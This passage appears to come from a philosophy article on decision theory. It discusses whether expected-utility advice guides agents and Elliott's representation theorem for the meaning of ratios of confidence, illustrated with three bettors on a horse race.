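However, the advice to maximise expected utility becomes much weaker. If Jones prefers to pour the whisky away, pouring it away has the higher utility, because his utilities are just a summary of what he prefers. He can't act against those utilities and still satisfy the axioms. The advice therefore amounts to "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", and Meacham and Weisberg observe that we don't need a representation theorem to derive that, since the argument started from it. Averages aren't special either, since "maximise the weighted geometric mean of e^des" is the same advice.

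This criticism is fair if the agent already has a preference between every two options, but most people don't. The woman may have firm preferences about simple gambles on the outings and the train but no view on an arrangement with three trains and two kinds of weather. She can calculate utilities and degrees of belief from her simple preferences, then use them to find the choice that fits those preferences. She may also discover that two of her preferences conflict, although she can't tell from the numbers which one to give up. So the advice can still guide her, even if the numbers are only a summary of her preferences.

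### What makes ratios of confidence meaningful

If degrees of belief describe something real, how much of their numerical detail is real too? When bel is 1/3 for one proposition and 1/6 for another, is the agent twice as confident of the first? Elliott addresses this in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a draft available by August 2026. He assumes that confidence is a real psychological quantity that helps cause preferences and isn't reducible to them.

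He starts with two rankings, one of the agent's preferences among Savage's acts and one of the propositions by how confident she is of them. There are finitely many states and outcomes, and eight conditions:

1. Her preferences are complete and transitive.
2. For any better and worse prize, she likes staking the better prize on P at least as much as staking it on Q exactly when she is at least as confident of P as of Q.
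3. She is exactly as confident of some proposition as of its negation.
4. If she is indifferent between two gambles on such a proposition, the places she would gain in her ranking of outcomes by switching gambles if it is true equal the places she would lose if it is false.
5. If we move the outcomes of two acts by the same number of places in the same states, her preference between the acts doesn't change.
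6. A better outcome in some states makes an act better, unless those states carry no weight with her.
7. The rates at which she trades gains in some states for gains in others are consistent.
8. There is a state such that one step up in any other state that carries weight is worth a whole number of steps up in this one.

From these conditions, Elliott proves that there is exactly one probability function with which the agent maximises expected utility, and that this function also matches her confidence ranking. Her utilities are unique except for their zero and unit. Conditions 3 to 5 adapt Davidson and Suppes's idea of evenly spaced outcomes. Elliott needs to show only that an expected-utility maximiser *could* meet all eight conditions. He doesn't claim that real people meet them or that rational people must.

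The probabilities come from the rate at which an agent would exchange utility if P is true for utility if P is false. If she is indifferent between gaining one unit of utility if P is true and gaining three units if it is false, she must give P three times as much weight as not-P. Unlike Ramsey, Elliott doesn't have to assume that the two weights add up to 1.

He calls a feature of the numbers *meaningful* if it is the same in every representation that values acts by multiplying weights by utilities and adding the results. When only one probability function fits the preferences, the other weights that fit are all multiples of it. For example, we could replace 0.6 and 0.4 with 60 and 40, and their ratio would still be 1.5. The ratios of the weights are therefore meaningful, but making the weights total 1 is a convention. The ratios can change if the rule for valuing acts has a different form.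 The 1-to-10 scale, which has a different rule, replaces 0.6 and 0.4 with 6.4 and 4.6, whose ratio is about 1.4.

We can illustrate the rest of Elliott's argument with the race between Ajax, Bella and Comet. Let three people, Ruth, Nora and Edith, share the woman's utilities for the outings. Each stays at home unless her bet wins:

| | Ajax | Bella | Comet | The garden if Bella wins is as good as |
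|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | the city if Comet wins |
| Nora | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | the seaside if Comet wins |
| Edith | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 | the mountains if Comet wins |

All three rank every proposition about the winner in the same order. But Ruth is twice as confident of Bella as of Comet, Nora three times and Edith four times, and their preferences differ accordingly. The ranking by confidence therefore can't explain what these ratios mean. Adding comparisons of *conditional* confidence would distinguish Ruth from the others, but Nora and Edith agree on all of those too. (Edith would need a sixth outcome, one step above the mountains, to meet condition 8.)

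The traditional explanation treats confidence like length, which we can measure by laying copies of a rod end to end. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti showed in 1976 that a similar explanation works for confidence when the ranking fits only one probability function, as it always does in Savage's theory. This explanation doesn't work for Ruth, Nora and Edith. We could look for further structure in their beliefs, such as judgements about which propositions are independent, but Elliott sees no need to when preferences already explain the ratios.

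He compares confidence to density. If we put two identical blocks together, we double the mass and the volume, but the density stays the same. To explain what it means for one material to be twice as dense as another, we have to refer to mass and volume. In the same way, being twice as confident of Bella as of Comet means giving a prize twice as much weight when it depends on Bella as when it depends on Comet.

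The explanation relies heavily on the assumption that preferences follow expected utility calculated with the agent's *real* confidence. Suppose a very mild version of Holmes's injury gave Ruth the same degrees of belief as Nora but didn't change Ruth's preferences. Her confidence ranking would be the same as before, so she would still meet all eight conditions. The theorem would still represent her as twice as confident of Bella as of Comet, when she was really three times as confident.
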